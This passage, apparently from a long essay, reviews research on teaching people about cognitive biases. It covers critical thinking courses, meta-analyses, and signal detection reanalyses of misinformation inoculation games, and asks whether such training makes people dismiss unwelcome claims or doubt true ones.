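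For students, the extra segment worked only when the videos had subtitles in their own language, so some of them may not have followed the story well enough to learn from it. The larger problem is that the segment gave viewers new facts. Suppose a video shows a student arriving late to class for the third time, and the extra segment reveals that he looks after a sick parent. A teacher who now judges him less harshly may have overcome a bias, or she may have reasoned well both times from the facts she had. This doubt does not apply to the later, unrelated tasks, on which teachers who had seen the extra segments were also less biased, though students were not. The teachers' result is one of the few signs that such brief training transfers to other tasks, although Stoycheff and colleagues measured it soon after the videos and not months later.

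### What the tests would miss

Most of these trials used problems that people have no feelings about and scored only the trainees' own answers. The student who wants phone bans could play *Missing*, learn to look for counterexamples in puzzles about cakes and neighbours, and still stop reading the study of forty schools.

The trials did include one test of how trainees judge other people's reasoning. The recognition test in Pittsburgh described people committing biases and asked which bias each had committed. But everyone it described was biased, so a trainee who saw bias everywhere would have lost no marks. Suppose a student takes a longer version that describes 24 biased people and 24 who reason well. Before the lesson, she calls 8 of the biased people biased, along with 3 of the others. After the lesson, she calls 17 of the biased people biased, along with 12 of the others. A test like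 Pittsburgh's would show her score rising from 33% to 71%, but the share of her accusations that are correct has fallen from 73% to 59%. Nobody knows whether real trainees change like this, but adding descriptions of people who reason well to the test would be an easy way to find out.

The fundamental attribution error also concerns how people judge others. In one standard test, participants who watch a quiz tend to think the person asking the questions is cleverer than the one answering, forgetting that the questioner chose the questions. Trained students in Paris made less of this kind of error than untrained ones (d = 0.63). People who have learned to look for the circumstances behind others' behavior might also be slower to blame an opponent's opinion on a flaw in his mind. That would make *Missing* safer than a lesson on confirmation bias alone. But the people being judged in these tests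 are strangers who have not contradicted anyone, and trainees may be less generous to an opponent.

None of the outcomes that Korteling and colleagues list measures how trainees judge an opponent's evidence. The nearest trial, from research on political hostility, tested *Perspectives*, the Constructive Dialogue Institute's online course of eight lessons on handling difficult conversations. According to Inside Higher Ed, the institute tested the course on 755 students at three colleges and universities. Students who took it showed less distrust of people with different politics, and more intellectual humility, than a control group. Welker, Duong and colleagues also followed the scores of 35,209 users in *The Online Educational Program 'Perspectives' Improves Affective Polarization, Intellectual Humility, and Conflict Management*.

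A lesson on disagreement can therefore lead students to report less hostility toward the other side. But *Perspectives* is about talking to opponents, and a course that mainly teaches the names of biases might have a different effect. As with the lessons on naive realism, the results don't show how students would judge their opponents' evidence.

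## Studies of critical thinking courses

Richard Paul's complaint was about semester-long courses, which give students far more practice than a game or a video can. Researchers have usually evaluated these courses with general reasoning tests. A recent study at an American state university tested for specific biases instead and found unusually large and lasting improvements.

### A course built on five rules

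Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 397 students in introductory philosophy courses. Of these, 113 took one of two critical thinking classes, and 284 took an introduction to philosophy or a course on moral problems. The students chose their own courses. The critical thinking classes covered many topics, but the researchers tested only five rules:

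- Causal rule: don't conclude that one thing caused another just because the two occurred together.
- Regression rule: expect an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one, and don't credit the change to something else without ruling this out.
- Sunk cost rule: ignore money, time and effort that you can't get back.
- Opportunity cost rule: compare an option with the best alternative before accepting or rejecting it.
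- Gambler's fallacy rule: don't expect a fair coin that has come up heads too often to make up for it with extra tails.

The teacher introduced each rule with a case so easy that most students already applied the rule to it. For the causal rule, someone eats a chocolate bar, gets spots the next day and blames the chocolate. For opportunity costs, someone who may keep one of three envelopes opens the first, finds $5 and takes it without looking in the others. Students could usually explain the mistake themselves, and then agreed in front of the class to follow the rule. The teacher also gave them a slogan to remember it by, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses". Bishop and colleagues call the public agreement the commitment step, and say that none of the thousands of students they have taught has publicly refused.

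The recognition step took up the rest of the semester. Students worked through mixed problems, including many in which people tend to overlook the rule. For example, they might consider whether capital punishment works, or whether an exercise programme does. Both questions call for the causal rule, but a student who doesn't notice this may answer the first from ideology and the second from personal experience. When students broke a rule, the teacher reminded them of the easy case and let them resolve the inconsistency themselves. This gave them practice in catching their own mistakes, which Paul thought ordinary courses neglected.

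The students took the same online test at the beginning and end of the semester. For each item, they read some facts and a conclusion, and rated how much reason the facts gave to accept it, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). In the item on the causal rule, the facts were that Moldova had passed a law against crime and that crime fell by 3% over the next two years. The conclusion was that the law had reduced crime. The researchers counted this as a weak reason at best, because crime might have fallen anyway.

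The table shows the average ratings. Lower ratings are better for the five rules, but the last two rows are sound arguments, which deserved a rating of at least 4.

| | Critical thinking, before | Critical thinking, after | Other courses, before | Other courses, after | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal rule | 4.34 | 2.73 | 4.54 | 4.65 | 0.91 |
| Regression rule | 4.52 | 2.04 | 4.74 | 4.96 | 1.42 |
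| Sunk cost rule | 5.37 | 1.41 | 5.53 | 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Opportunity cost rule | 5.38 | 2.24 | 5.38 | 5.65 | 1.35 |
| Gambler's fallacy rule | 2.19 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| Sound causal argument | 4.21 | 3.97 | 4.15 | 4.24 | 0.15 |
| Sound argument about a choice | 6.10 | 5.88 | 6.17 | 6.12 | 0.08 |

The critical thinking students improved greatly on four of the rules. They had little room to improve on the gambler's fallacy, because most students answered that item well from the start. Students in the ordinary philosophy courses did not improve on any rule. Bishop and colleagues looked at earlier attempts to reduce the same four biases and found none with an effect above 0.75. For instance, a statistics course had improved students' reasoning about regression in two sports problems, with effects of 0.42 and 0.48.

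Sixteen months later, the researchers emailed everyone a test with new problems. Only 94 people completed it, 28 of them from the critical thinking classes, but those 28 still did better on the same four rules. The published effects of 0.83 to 1.06 describe the pattern across all three tests. On the last test alone, the groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations on the regression rule and 1.5 on the opportunity cost rule, and the differences on the other two rules were in between. People who liked the course may have been more likely to reply, though about a quarter of each group replied.

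### The two sound arguments

A student could do well on all five rules by rejecting every argument. The two sound arguments were included to detect this. In one, the facts about Moldova were the same, and crime had fallen by only 1% in similar countries without such a law. In the other, the conclusion was not to sign a contract that would lose $50,000, when the best alternative would make a large profit.

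The critical thinking students rated both arguments lower after the course, but the falls were small enough to be due to chance. Relative to the other students' ratings, theirs fell by 0.33 points for the sound argument about Moldova and by 1.72 for the flawed one. They had mostly learned to notice the missing comparison, rather than just becoming harder to convince.

After sixteen months, however, the critical thinking students rated two new sound arguments lower than the other students did (3.68 against 4.17 for the causal argument, and 5.57 against 6.27 for the one about a choice). Their average for the causal argument was below 4, the lowest rating the researchers considered correct. The two groups' ratings of the argument about a choice changed in significantly different ways over the three tests.

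Bishop and colleagues say it is unclear how to interpret this. The course may have made some students too sceptical or taught them not to be too sure of a conclusion. A low rating can be reasonable, since even similar countries differ in many ways that affect crime. Two arguments are too few to decide between these explanations.

### What the course leaves open

The researchers tested each rule with only one item per test, so the exact size of the improvements is uncertain. They had not registered their plans in advance. One of them also taught the critical thinking classes, so some of the benefit may have come from that teacher's skill, and other teachers might not get the same results. An earlier study by the same team, with 147 critical thinking students and 248 others, found similar improvements that lasted 19 weeks, but it included no sound arguments, so it could not check whether students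 had become more sceptical of those too.

The two groups had similar scores at the beginning, so self-selection cannot easily explain the results. But students who choose a critical thinking course may want to reason better, and so may learn more from it than students who have to take one.

A more important limitation for the claim that learning about biases does harm is that none of the five rules concerned confirmation bias. Bishop and colleagues chose rules that are easy to test because a single answer shows whether a student has broken one. Researchers can usually detect confirmation bias only by comparing how someone treats welcome and unwelcome evidence. The test problems were also about topics such as Moldovan crime and a swimming coach's awards, on which few students would have had strong opinions.

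The causal rule would be useful to the student who wants phone bans. Neither of the two articles she bases her view on compared schools that have a ban with schools that don't, and the first argument about Moldova has the same flaw. After such a course, she could probably find the flaw if a teacher put the articles in a test, but she might still look for it only in articles that oppose bans.

### The wider record

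Philip Abrami and colleagues (2015) carried out a much broader meta-analysis of critical thinking lessons, from primary school to adult education. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) summarizes their main figures. They started with 867 effect sizes, then excluded studies that lacked a comparison group or an established test, among others. The remaining 341 effect sizes averaged 0.30, so the average student who had the lessons did better than about 62% of those who did not.

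They also compared ways of teaching:

| Kind of teaching | Average effect (g) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking as a separate subject | 0.26 | 44 |
| Within another subject, with its principles explained | 0.29 | 152 |
| Within another subject, without explaining them | 0.23 | 61 |
| General lessons combined with teaching in a subject | 0.38 | 84 |

The differences between these were not statistically significant. Lessons that combined discussion, realistic problems and individual mentoring had the largest average effect, 0.57, but only 19 results came from such lessons.

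In 80 of the 341 results, students who had the lessons did worse than the comparison group. The results varied more than chance can explain, though chance would produce some negative results even if every course helped a little. Abrami and colleagues could not work out why some courses failed. The tests did not measure how firmly students held their beliefs, so these failures are not evidence that the lessons entrenched those beliefs.

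Huber and Kuncel (2016), in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, combined 71 research reports spanning 48 years to estimate how much students improve over their whole time at university. According to the American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot* (2015), they estimated that a student who begins at the 50th percentile reaches the 72nd after four years, an effect size of nearly 0.6. Some of this gain may come from growing older rather than from attending university.

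Adding lessons in critical thinking did not produce larger long-term gains. Nursing programmes have to teach critical thinking, for example, but nursing students improved no more than others. Huber pointed out that these lessons also take time away from reading, writing, mathematics and technical skills. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) draws a similar conclusion from research on special courses, and adds that logic, philosophy and statistics do not seem to work especially well either.

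The two meta-analyses may both be right. Students who take a critical thinking course could be ahead at the end of it, and the others could catch up over the next few years. Bishop's result is harder to reconcile with this because the effect lasted sixteen months, but Bishop and colleagues tested the same rules they had taught. A general test might have no questions about sunk costs, and then even mastering them would not raise a student's score.

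### Weak designs and self-reports

Much of the newer research is too weak to be conclusive. *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education* (Schoute and Alexander, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of undergraduates published between 2010 and 2023. Of these, 37 found at least one improvement. But only four studies randomly assigned students to a course or a comparison group, and another ten lacked a comparison group, a test before the course, or both.

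In 24 studies, the researchers relied entirely on what students said about themselves. Results were positive for 24 of 30 measures based on students' opinions of their own thinking or attitudes, compared with 11 of 17 tests of their reasoning. Some researchers also declared success too easily. One team gave students a test with eight parts, found improvement on two, and concluded that the course had worked. Schoute and Alexander found no sign that teaching critical thinking explicitly worked better than building it into the usual lessons. About four in five studies of each approach reported an improvement.

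The same problems make it hard to tell whether studying philosophy improves reasoning. Philosophy students tend to do well on tests of whether people question an obvious answer, but reflective people may be more likely to choose philosophy. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025), Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez compare philosophy students with others, adjust for differences already present in their first year, and argue that the subject does help. Such adjustments can only correct for differences that researchers have measured. Better evidence comes from a 2023 controlled study by Kerem Oktar and colleagues, in which students who took a philosophy course became more reflective than those who took a course in another subject. But other researchers have found that professional philosophers show many of the same biases as everyone else.

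### Whether critical thinking is a general skill

Some critics think these courses are bound to disappoint, because people can think critically only about subjects they know well. The cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham argued in 2008 that students told to look at an issue from several sides will learn that they should, but cannot do so if they know too little to see what the other sides are. The educational psychologist John Sweller goes further and holds that no teaching method has been shown to produce critical thinking as a skill in its own right. He told EducationHQ that if you can think critically about something, "it's because you have a lot of knowledge about it".

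Michael Noetel, who worked on the meta-analysis by Swaryandini and colleagues, disagrees. He argues that students cannot learn to make good decisions without learning how decisions go wrong, and that biases are the most predictable way they do. His team's results also show that students can learn to avoid several biases fairly quickly. This contradicts the claim that nothing general can be taught, but it does not show that students use what they have learned in unfamiliar situations. His team also found that training had little success in reducing confirmation bias.

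In a 2016 experiment that supports the critics, Dawit Tiruneh and colleagues redesigned a university course on electricity and magnetism to encourage critical thinking. Schoute and Alexander report that students on the new course did better than a comparison group on a test of critical thinking about physics, but not on a general test of critical thinking. *Effectiveness of Critical Thinking Instruction in Higher Education*, an earlier review of 33 studies by Tiruneh, Verburgh and Elen, found no teaching strategy that reliably helped students both acquire critical thinking and transfer it. *Easier Said Than Taught*, a 2026 review, likewise concludes that teaching within a subject helps students with similar problems, but that transfer to new situations remains hard to achieve.

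Bishop's results count against the strongest version of this view. Students learned a few simple rules and applied them to problems about crime, baseball and holidays, and more than a year later to problems about water pollution, swimming and war. The problems required hardly any knowledge of these subjects. However, they all came from the same researchers and had the same format of facts followed by a conclusion, which may have reminded students of the course. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far the rules would transfer to other settings.

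General rules and subject knowledge can also help a student notice different problems in a study. A student who has learned the causal rule can see that a study of phone bans needs a comparison group, but she has to know something about how schools work to ask whether the schools in the study enforced their bans.

Lessons about bias could therefore be easier to misuse than to use well. The student needs to know about schools and statistics to judge a study of phone bans, but she can accuse the researchers of confirmation bias without knowing about either. If Sweller and Willingham are right, a general course might equip her to make such accusations on every subject while improving her judgement on only a few. The studies of critical thinking courses have not tested this, because they did not record how often students accused others of bias.

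### What the standard tests measure

Most standard tests of critical thinking contain problems with right answers. In the Watson–Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, one of the oldest, people draw inferences, recognise assumptions and evaluate arguments. Another widely used test follows a scheme by the psychologist Diane Halpern. In a review of teaching through problems and projects, Loyens, van Meerten and colleagues (2023) divide this scheme into verbal reasoning, argument analysis, hypothesis testing, judging likelihoods, and making decisions or solving problems.

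The Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA+) tests critical thinking, problem solving and written communication, according to a description quoted in Conversable Economist's *Higher Education and Critical Thinking* (2022). It includes longer written tasks. In one sample task, students read background documents and write a report on whether to endorse a political candidate. This is closer to a real political judgement than a puzzle is, but the candidate is fictional, so students have no past loyalty to defend.

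In 1990, a panel of 46 experts on critical thinking described the ideal critical thinker as fair-minded and honest about personal biases. Researchers usually measure such attitudes with questionnaires like the California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory, in which students describe themselves. Research on the bias blind spot suggests that these self-descriptions are unreliable. A general questionnaire also may not show how a student's attitudes vary by topic. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on critical thinking notes that someone can be open-minded about science but not about religion.

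None of these tests compares students' answers with their existing beliefs, so none shows whether students judge arguments for their own views as strictly as arguments against them. A student who looks for mistakes only in views she opposes could get full marks on a test about subjects she doesn't care about. Abrami and colleagues acknowledge that the tests in their meta-analysis tend to measure critical thinking in what Paul called the weak sense.

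Researchers could adapt Bishop's items to detect this fault. In one version, a school bans phones, marks rise the next year, and the conclusion is that the ban raised marks. In the other, marks stay the same, and the conclusion is that the ban had no effect. Both lack a comparison with schools that allowed phones, so a student who has learned the causal rule should give both a low rating, whatever she thinks of bans. If she supports bans and rates the first argument 5 and the second 1, she knows the rule but is applying it only to the argument she disagrees with.

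## Whether training in spotting errors makes people doubt true claims

A student may reject more flawed arguments after a lesson because she is better at recognising them, or because she is harder to convince of anything. Bishop's course included a few sound arguments to test whether students had become too doubtful in general, but many lessons in judging information do not test for this.

The American researcher danah boyd argued in a 2017 essay, *Did Media Literacy Backfire?*, that media literacy lessons can teach distrust. Schools told students to question what they read and do their own research. In boyd's view, many people learned to doubt newspapers and experts without learning whom to trust instead, so they relied on their own experience or whatever a search turned up. Some students she met had heard that Wikipedia was unreliable and concluded that they should use the first result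 on Google. She based her argument on her own observations and did not measure how any lesson affected people's judgement.

### How signal detection separates skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory assumes that the student first senses how doubtful a claim seems, then rejects it if it seems more doubtful than a certain cut-off. False claims usually seem more doubtful than true ones, but some true claims sound absurd and some false ones sound sensible. She can therefore reject more claims by lowering her cut-off, without getting any better at telling true from false.

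Suppose she judges 100 true and 100 false claims before a lesson, and as many equally difficult ones afterwards.

| | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Correct answers out of 200 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 60 | 20 | 140 | 1.10 |
| After the lesson | 75 | 35 | 140 | 1.06 |

She catches 15 more falsehoods but also rejects 15 more true claims, so she gives no more correct answers than before.

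The last column gives d′ ("d prime"), the standard index of discrimination, which is different from the effect size d. It measures how much more doubtful the average false claim seems to her than the average true claim, in units of the spread of her impressions. To calculate it, researchers convert each percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero, and take the difference. Before the lesson, 60% becomes 0.253 and 20% becomes -0.842, a difference of 1.10. Afterwards, 75% becomes 0.674 and 35% becomes -0.385, a difference of 1.06. So the lesson has hardly changed her discrimination and has mainly made her more willing to reject claims.

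Whether the change harms her depends on how many of the claims she reads are true. If 900 of the next 1,000 are true, she will reject about 15 more false claims than she would have before the lesson, but also about 135 more true ones.

Comparing the two percentages without calculating d′ can also mislead. A more trusting student might reject 17% of false claims and 2% of true ones before a lesson, and 43% and 10% after it. She seems to judge better, because her rejections of false claims rose by 26 percentage points and those of true claims by only 8. But her d′ is about 1.10 both times, which means she has only moved her cut-off for rejecting claims.

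### Games that teach the tricks of fake news

Researchers have mainly used this method to study "inoculation", which shows people weakened examples of misleading techniques so that they recognise them later. In *Bad News*, an online game that takes about 15 minutes, players pose as producers of fake news and win followers by impersonating people, stirring up emotions and spreading conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. In the original studies, people rated news items before and after playing, and the researchers concluded that the games made them better at spotting misinformation.

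Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these papers, which had 17,867 participants. People had rated the items on a seven-point scale, so the researchers could treat each point as a possible cut-off and plot the results as a curve. The area under the curve measures discrimination. It is 0.5 for someone guessing and 1 for someone who always rates true items above false ones.

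People who played the games got slightly better at telling true items from false ones (d = 0.17), but so did people who played Tetris or did nothing (d = 0.09). The difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. However, the players' tendency to call items false increased by 0.41 more than the comparison groups' did, as we would expect if the games made people more distrustful of all items, true or false.

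The original researchers missed this partly because they paid little attention to true news. Participants in one experiment rated 18 false items and three true ones, and the published analysis left out the true ones. In the largest study, which had 13,564 players in the reanalysis, players did get slightly better at telling true news from false. But one of the study's two true items said President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border, and the other was about Brexit. Both had been in the news so much that a short game was unlikely to make anyone doubt them.

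Modirrousta-Galian and Higham offer several explanations for the players' distrust. The games may have made players suspicious of news in general. Players may instead have learned to recognise emotional or divisive language correctly, then noticed it in true headlines, because respectable newspapers use it too. A student who has learned the signs of confirmation bias could go wrong in the same way, since researchers often show them even when their studies are sound. Players may also have noticed that most of the test items were false and adjusted their answers, but this can't explain the results for *Go Viral!*, whose tests had equal numbers of true and false items.

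Other teams have had similar results with *Bad News*. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports on four groups of Canadian undergraduates who each reran one of the original experiments with more true tweets. Among the 180 students who played the game, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true ones by 0.51. They did not get better at telling true tweets from false ones.

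An Indian study of about 1,000 people was an exception, with a gain in discrimination of 0.45. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Overall, they found no significant change in either discrimination or readiness to call headlines false.

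Players may need practice at recognising true news as well as false news. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added exercises that gave people feedback on their judgements. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary of one experiment with 2,558 people, discrimination between true and false news rose by 0.06 among those who did the exercises after the game, but did not change reliably among those who only played. Those who did the exercises also became less distrustful than those who only played (0.16 against 0.35). These benefits are small, but they fit the finding from bias training that feedback helps more than explanation alone.

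### The dispute over the games

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation made misinformation less credible to people (d = -0.36) and real information more credible (d = 0.20). If this is right, inoculation does not make people distrust information in general.

In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) responded to the critics by using their method, signal detection theory, to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them more distrustful in general. Their analysis is much broader than the 2023 one, and if the result holds, these lessons work as intended.

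However, all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford points out that they might therefore share a flaw, which more experiments of the same kind would not fix. For instance, if the false items in every experiment had unrealistically clear signs of being false, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw, and says the new analysis made him more inclined to think inoculation works.

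A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reaches the opposite conclusion. It pools 30 experiments with 30,530 people and finds that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call information false but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers made them better at telling the two apart without making them more distrustful. This suggests that some people can already judge news better than they usually do, but need a reason to make the effort.

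The preprint also covers lessons that made people aware of bias, which are closer to the subject of Yudkowsky's essay than games about fake news are. These lessons had no significant effect on how well people told true news from false, or on how much they distrusted news in general.

The newest published meta-analysis, by Simchon and colleagues, supports inoculation. It includes more inoculation experiments than the preprint, whose 30 experiments also cover other kinds of lessons. But independent tests of *Bad News* mostly found no improvement in players' ability to tell true claims from false ones. The games may still make some people more distrustful without making them better judges, though the case for this is weaker than it seemed in 2023.

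### Tips, fact-checks and lessons about sources

Much shorter lessons may also cause distrust. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news reports about misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They compared the usual version of each with a new one that they hoped would do less harm. For example, the usual literacy tips explained how to spot fake news, while the new ones explained how to spot political bias in reporting. The researchers expected the new tips to cause less distrust because these would also help people recognise balanced reporting.

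Participants saw one of these materials or none, then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. Nearly all the materials reduced belief in the false claims, but most also reduced belief in the true ones, and the new versions did not solve this problem. The effects were clearest in the United States and Poland, and mostly too small to be reliable in Hong Kong.

This is better evidence that such lessons can make people doubt true claims than boyd's observations are, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the materials. But in their main analysis, they looked at belief in true and false claims separately and did not calculate d′. People can believe both kinds of claim less and still get better at telling them apart, if their belief in the false claims falls by enough.

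Extra distrust is a bigger problem if people are already too sceptical. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, report on 303 results from 67 papers about how people judge news. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of these results. But in 203 of the results, they erred slightly more by doubting true news than by believing false news. A lesson that only makes people readier to reject news would add to this more common mistake.

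Teaching people to check sources may work better than teaching them to notice suspicious language. In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) combined 64 controlled experiments on lessons in judging the credibility of sources. The average effect was g = 0.42, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had the lesson did better than about 66% of those without it. But the results varied widely. Fendt and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could be anywhere from -0.33 to 1.17, so some lessons may leave students worse at judging sources.

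The lessons followed four approaches. Some taught students to consider when and why someone wrote a document, as historians do. Others taught them to identify the author and any biases the author may have, or to compare several texts on the same subject. The most effective approach was lateral reading, in which students leave a website and look for information about it on other sites, as professional fact-checkers do.

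The student who wants phone bans did something similar when she looked up who wrote the study of forty schools and found the newspaper column. To use the method properly, she also needed to look for what other researchers thought of the study and check who wrote the two articles she liked. The meta-analysis measured how well students judged sources, but not whether they had become better at telling good sources from bad or only more distrustful. It therefore can't show whether students also learned to reject good sources, or whether they checked some sources more readily than others.

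### Doubting only unwelcome claims

Even a study that calculates d′ can miss selective dismissal, because it usually combines claims people like with claims they don't. Suppose half of the 100 true claims in the worked example suit the student's political views and half do not. The rise in her rejections of true claims, from 20 to 35, could have happened in two ways.

| | Welcome true claims rejected, out of 50 | Unwelcome true claims rejected, out of 50 | Total |
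|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| After, with blanket distrust | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| After, with selective dismissal | 8 | 27 | 35 |

If she also rejects 75 false claims in both cases, her overall d′ is 1.06 in each. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to count her rejections of welcome and unwelcome true claims separately, and check whether the gap between the counts grows more than it does among people who had no lesson. If they also sort the false claims this way, they can calculate a separate d′ and cut-off for each kind of claim.

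Researchers already measure something like this gap. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people's ability to tell true from false, their general readiness to call things false, and their tendency to more readily accept claims that agree with their views. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes an earlier study of statements for and against COVID-19 vaccines. In that study, the difference between people's cut-offs for accepting the two kinds of statement was a better predictor of belief in misinformation than their ability to tell true from false. But the study measured a bias that people already had, not the effect of a lesson.

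A few studies of lessons come close to testing this. *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2024) found that an inoculation game made people less likely to believe misinformation from news outlets on their own political side. This means they did not use the lesson only against their opponents. But it does not rule out that they also rejected more true claims from the other side.

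*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports how one lesson affected people's judgement of true and false statements for and against climate action. The lesson made people slightly better at spotting false statements against climate action (an effect of 0.11) and did not noticeably change their judgement of true statements on either side. This is a good sign, but the researchers sorted the statements by which side they supported, not by whether each participant agreed with them. If supporters of climate action had become more suspicious of true statements against it, and opponents less suspicious, the averages might have hidden both changes.

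No published study appears to have tested whether a lesson makes people reject more of the true claims they dislike while still accepting those that suit them. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, a research plan registered in December 2024, proposes to pool original data from many experiments and check whether lessons affect how people judge politically welcome and unwelcome news differently. When Pfänder and Altay presented the project in June 2025, they had data from 13 experiments and said it was not yet clear whether such lessons improve people's judgement or just make them more sceptical. Those experiments mostly tested warnings, labels and media literacy tips, so even the finished analysis may provide little evidence about lessons on cognitive biases.

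## What this means for teaching critical thinking

Many critical thinking textbooks now cover cognitive biases, with names, definitions and a few well-known experiments. The assumption behind this, which Kenyon and Beaulac call the "intuitive approach", is that students who learn facts about biases will become reasonably good at noticing and reducing them, including their own. Kenyon and Beaulac think this is mostly false. A student can accept that she is generally prone to confirmation bias and still believe, each time she considers the matter, that she isn't showing it.

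Facts about biases are easy to teach and remember, but they do little to improve judgement. Considering other possibilities does improve it, and Kenyon and Beaulac regard this as the most effective method psychologists have found. But in experiments, experimenters tell participants when to do this and often guide them through it. A student working alone may forget to, may not want to, or may think only of alternatives that are easy to reject.

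### Four levels of debiasing

Kenyon and Beaulac try to resolve the dilemma by broadening what counts as debiasing. They distinguish four levels of debiasing and illustrate them with a hiring committee, but the levels also apply to a classroom. Suppose students mark one another's essays on phone bans, and a student who supports bans is inclined to give low marks to essays that oppose them. The examples in this table are invented.

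| Level | What happens to the bias | Classroom example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It never arises | Her family argued both sides of everything at dinner, so she grew up without this inclination |
| 2 | She corrects it herself | She gives an essay 4 out of 10, wonders if she is being unfair, rereads it and gives it 7 |
| 3 | Something around her prompts her to correct it | She changes the 4 to a 7 after reading a reminder at the top of the marking sheet |
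| 4 | It remains but doesn't affect the result | She still gives the essay 4, but two classmates with other views also mark it, and the teacher uses the middle mark |

Teachers who take the intuitive approach aim for level 1 and hope to reach at least level 2. Kenyon and Beaulac think this is practically impossible, and want courses to spend much more time on levels 3 and 4. They compare this to treating a gambling addiction, where a therapist teaches the patient both to stay away from casinos and to resist gambling once inside one.

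Blind marking works at level 4. A teacher who can't see the names on essays can't favour the students she likes, even unknowingly. The best-known evidence for such procedures comes from orchestras. According to a 2000 study that Kenyon and Beaulac cite, a woman's chance of being offered a job was 60% higher when musicians played behind a screen throughout the auditions. The researchers compared orchestras' existing practices rather than assigning screens at random, so the exact figure is uncertain. Hiding names doesn't stop a marker from giving an essay a lower mark because she dislikes its conclusion.

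Teachers can hide a study's conclusion until students have judged its method. If the study is about schools, for example, students could first read how the researchers chose the schools and measured marks. A 2005 experiment on hiring gives some reason to expect this to help. Evaluators tended to redefine merit to fit the male candidates, but did so less if they had committed to criteria before learning about the applicants. It is a guess that hiding the conclusion would also make people read research more fairly.

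Some teachers may object that students who follow such a procedure aren't thinking critically, since it works whether or not they understand it. Kenyon and Beaulac reply that people exercise critical thinking when they decide to adopt the procedure. But this reply applies only to students who make that decision themselves. If the teacher always hides the results, students may be no better prepared for a newspaper article with the result in its headline. Kenyon and Beaulac want students to practise setting up their own procedures, but admit there is little direct evidence that a course can teach this. They point out that teachers already learn blind marking from their colleagues.

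### Habits that don't depend on noticing a bias

In *Critical Thinking and Cognitive Bias*, Maynes (2015) replies that students can learn to reduce their biases on their own, provided they don't have to detect them first. He shares the worry that courses might only equip students to "rationalize their prejudices and bully opponents". His solution is to tie each method to a situation that students can easily recognise. Students keep a table of how, when and why to use each method. For example, they should consider the opposite whenever the stakes are high or people seriously disagree. So the student would consider the opposite every time she read about phone bans, because people disagree about them, and not just when she suspected herself of bias.

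Maynes supports this with several exercises. Students write down their values on an issue before reading about it, so they can see which views they would be reluctant to give up. They use a short checklist, with questions such as whether the other side would accept their summary of its arguments. They also keep a weekly journal describing how they applied one of the methods to an argument they made.

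Considering the opposite has the best experimental support of the methods here. In the 1984 death penalty experiment, it worked better than trying to be fair. Maynes also cites a study in which car mechanics and dealers valued a car after hearing the seller's estimate. Those who heard 5,000 German marks valued it at 3,563 on average, and those who heard 2,800 valued it at 2,520. When the researchers also asked what might be wrong with the seller's figure, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, so the gap shrank by two thirds. In both studies, however, the researchers prompted people to consider the opposite. Maynes does not report whether his students do so after the course, and he notes that studies disagree about whether such habits carry over from one subject to another.

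If students forget to check their own reasoning, a teacher can make the check a fixed step in every assignment, which helps at least while they have assignments to do. The step should be a single question, such as "Would you have accepted this method if it had produced the opposite result?", because asking for a long list of reasons can backfire.

Maynes also has students explain how something works instead of defending their opinion of it. In one experiment he cites, people who explained how a policy such as sanctions on Iran would work were afterwards more moderate and less confident than people who gave reasons for their views. The student could try to explain exactly how a phone ban would raise marks.

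Hane and Brister (2022), in *A Classroom Intervention to Reduce Confirmation Bias*, tested a similar approach with first-year science students. Before the lesson, students searched the internet for sources on a controversy, such as whether to bring back extinct species, and explained their position. In class, they heard a short lecture on biases and tried a number puzzle much like Wason's. Then they reviewed their own searches for signs of confirmation bias. One student who had looked up fracking admitted searching only for reasons it was bad for the environment.

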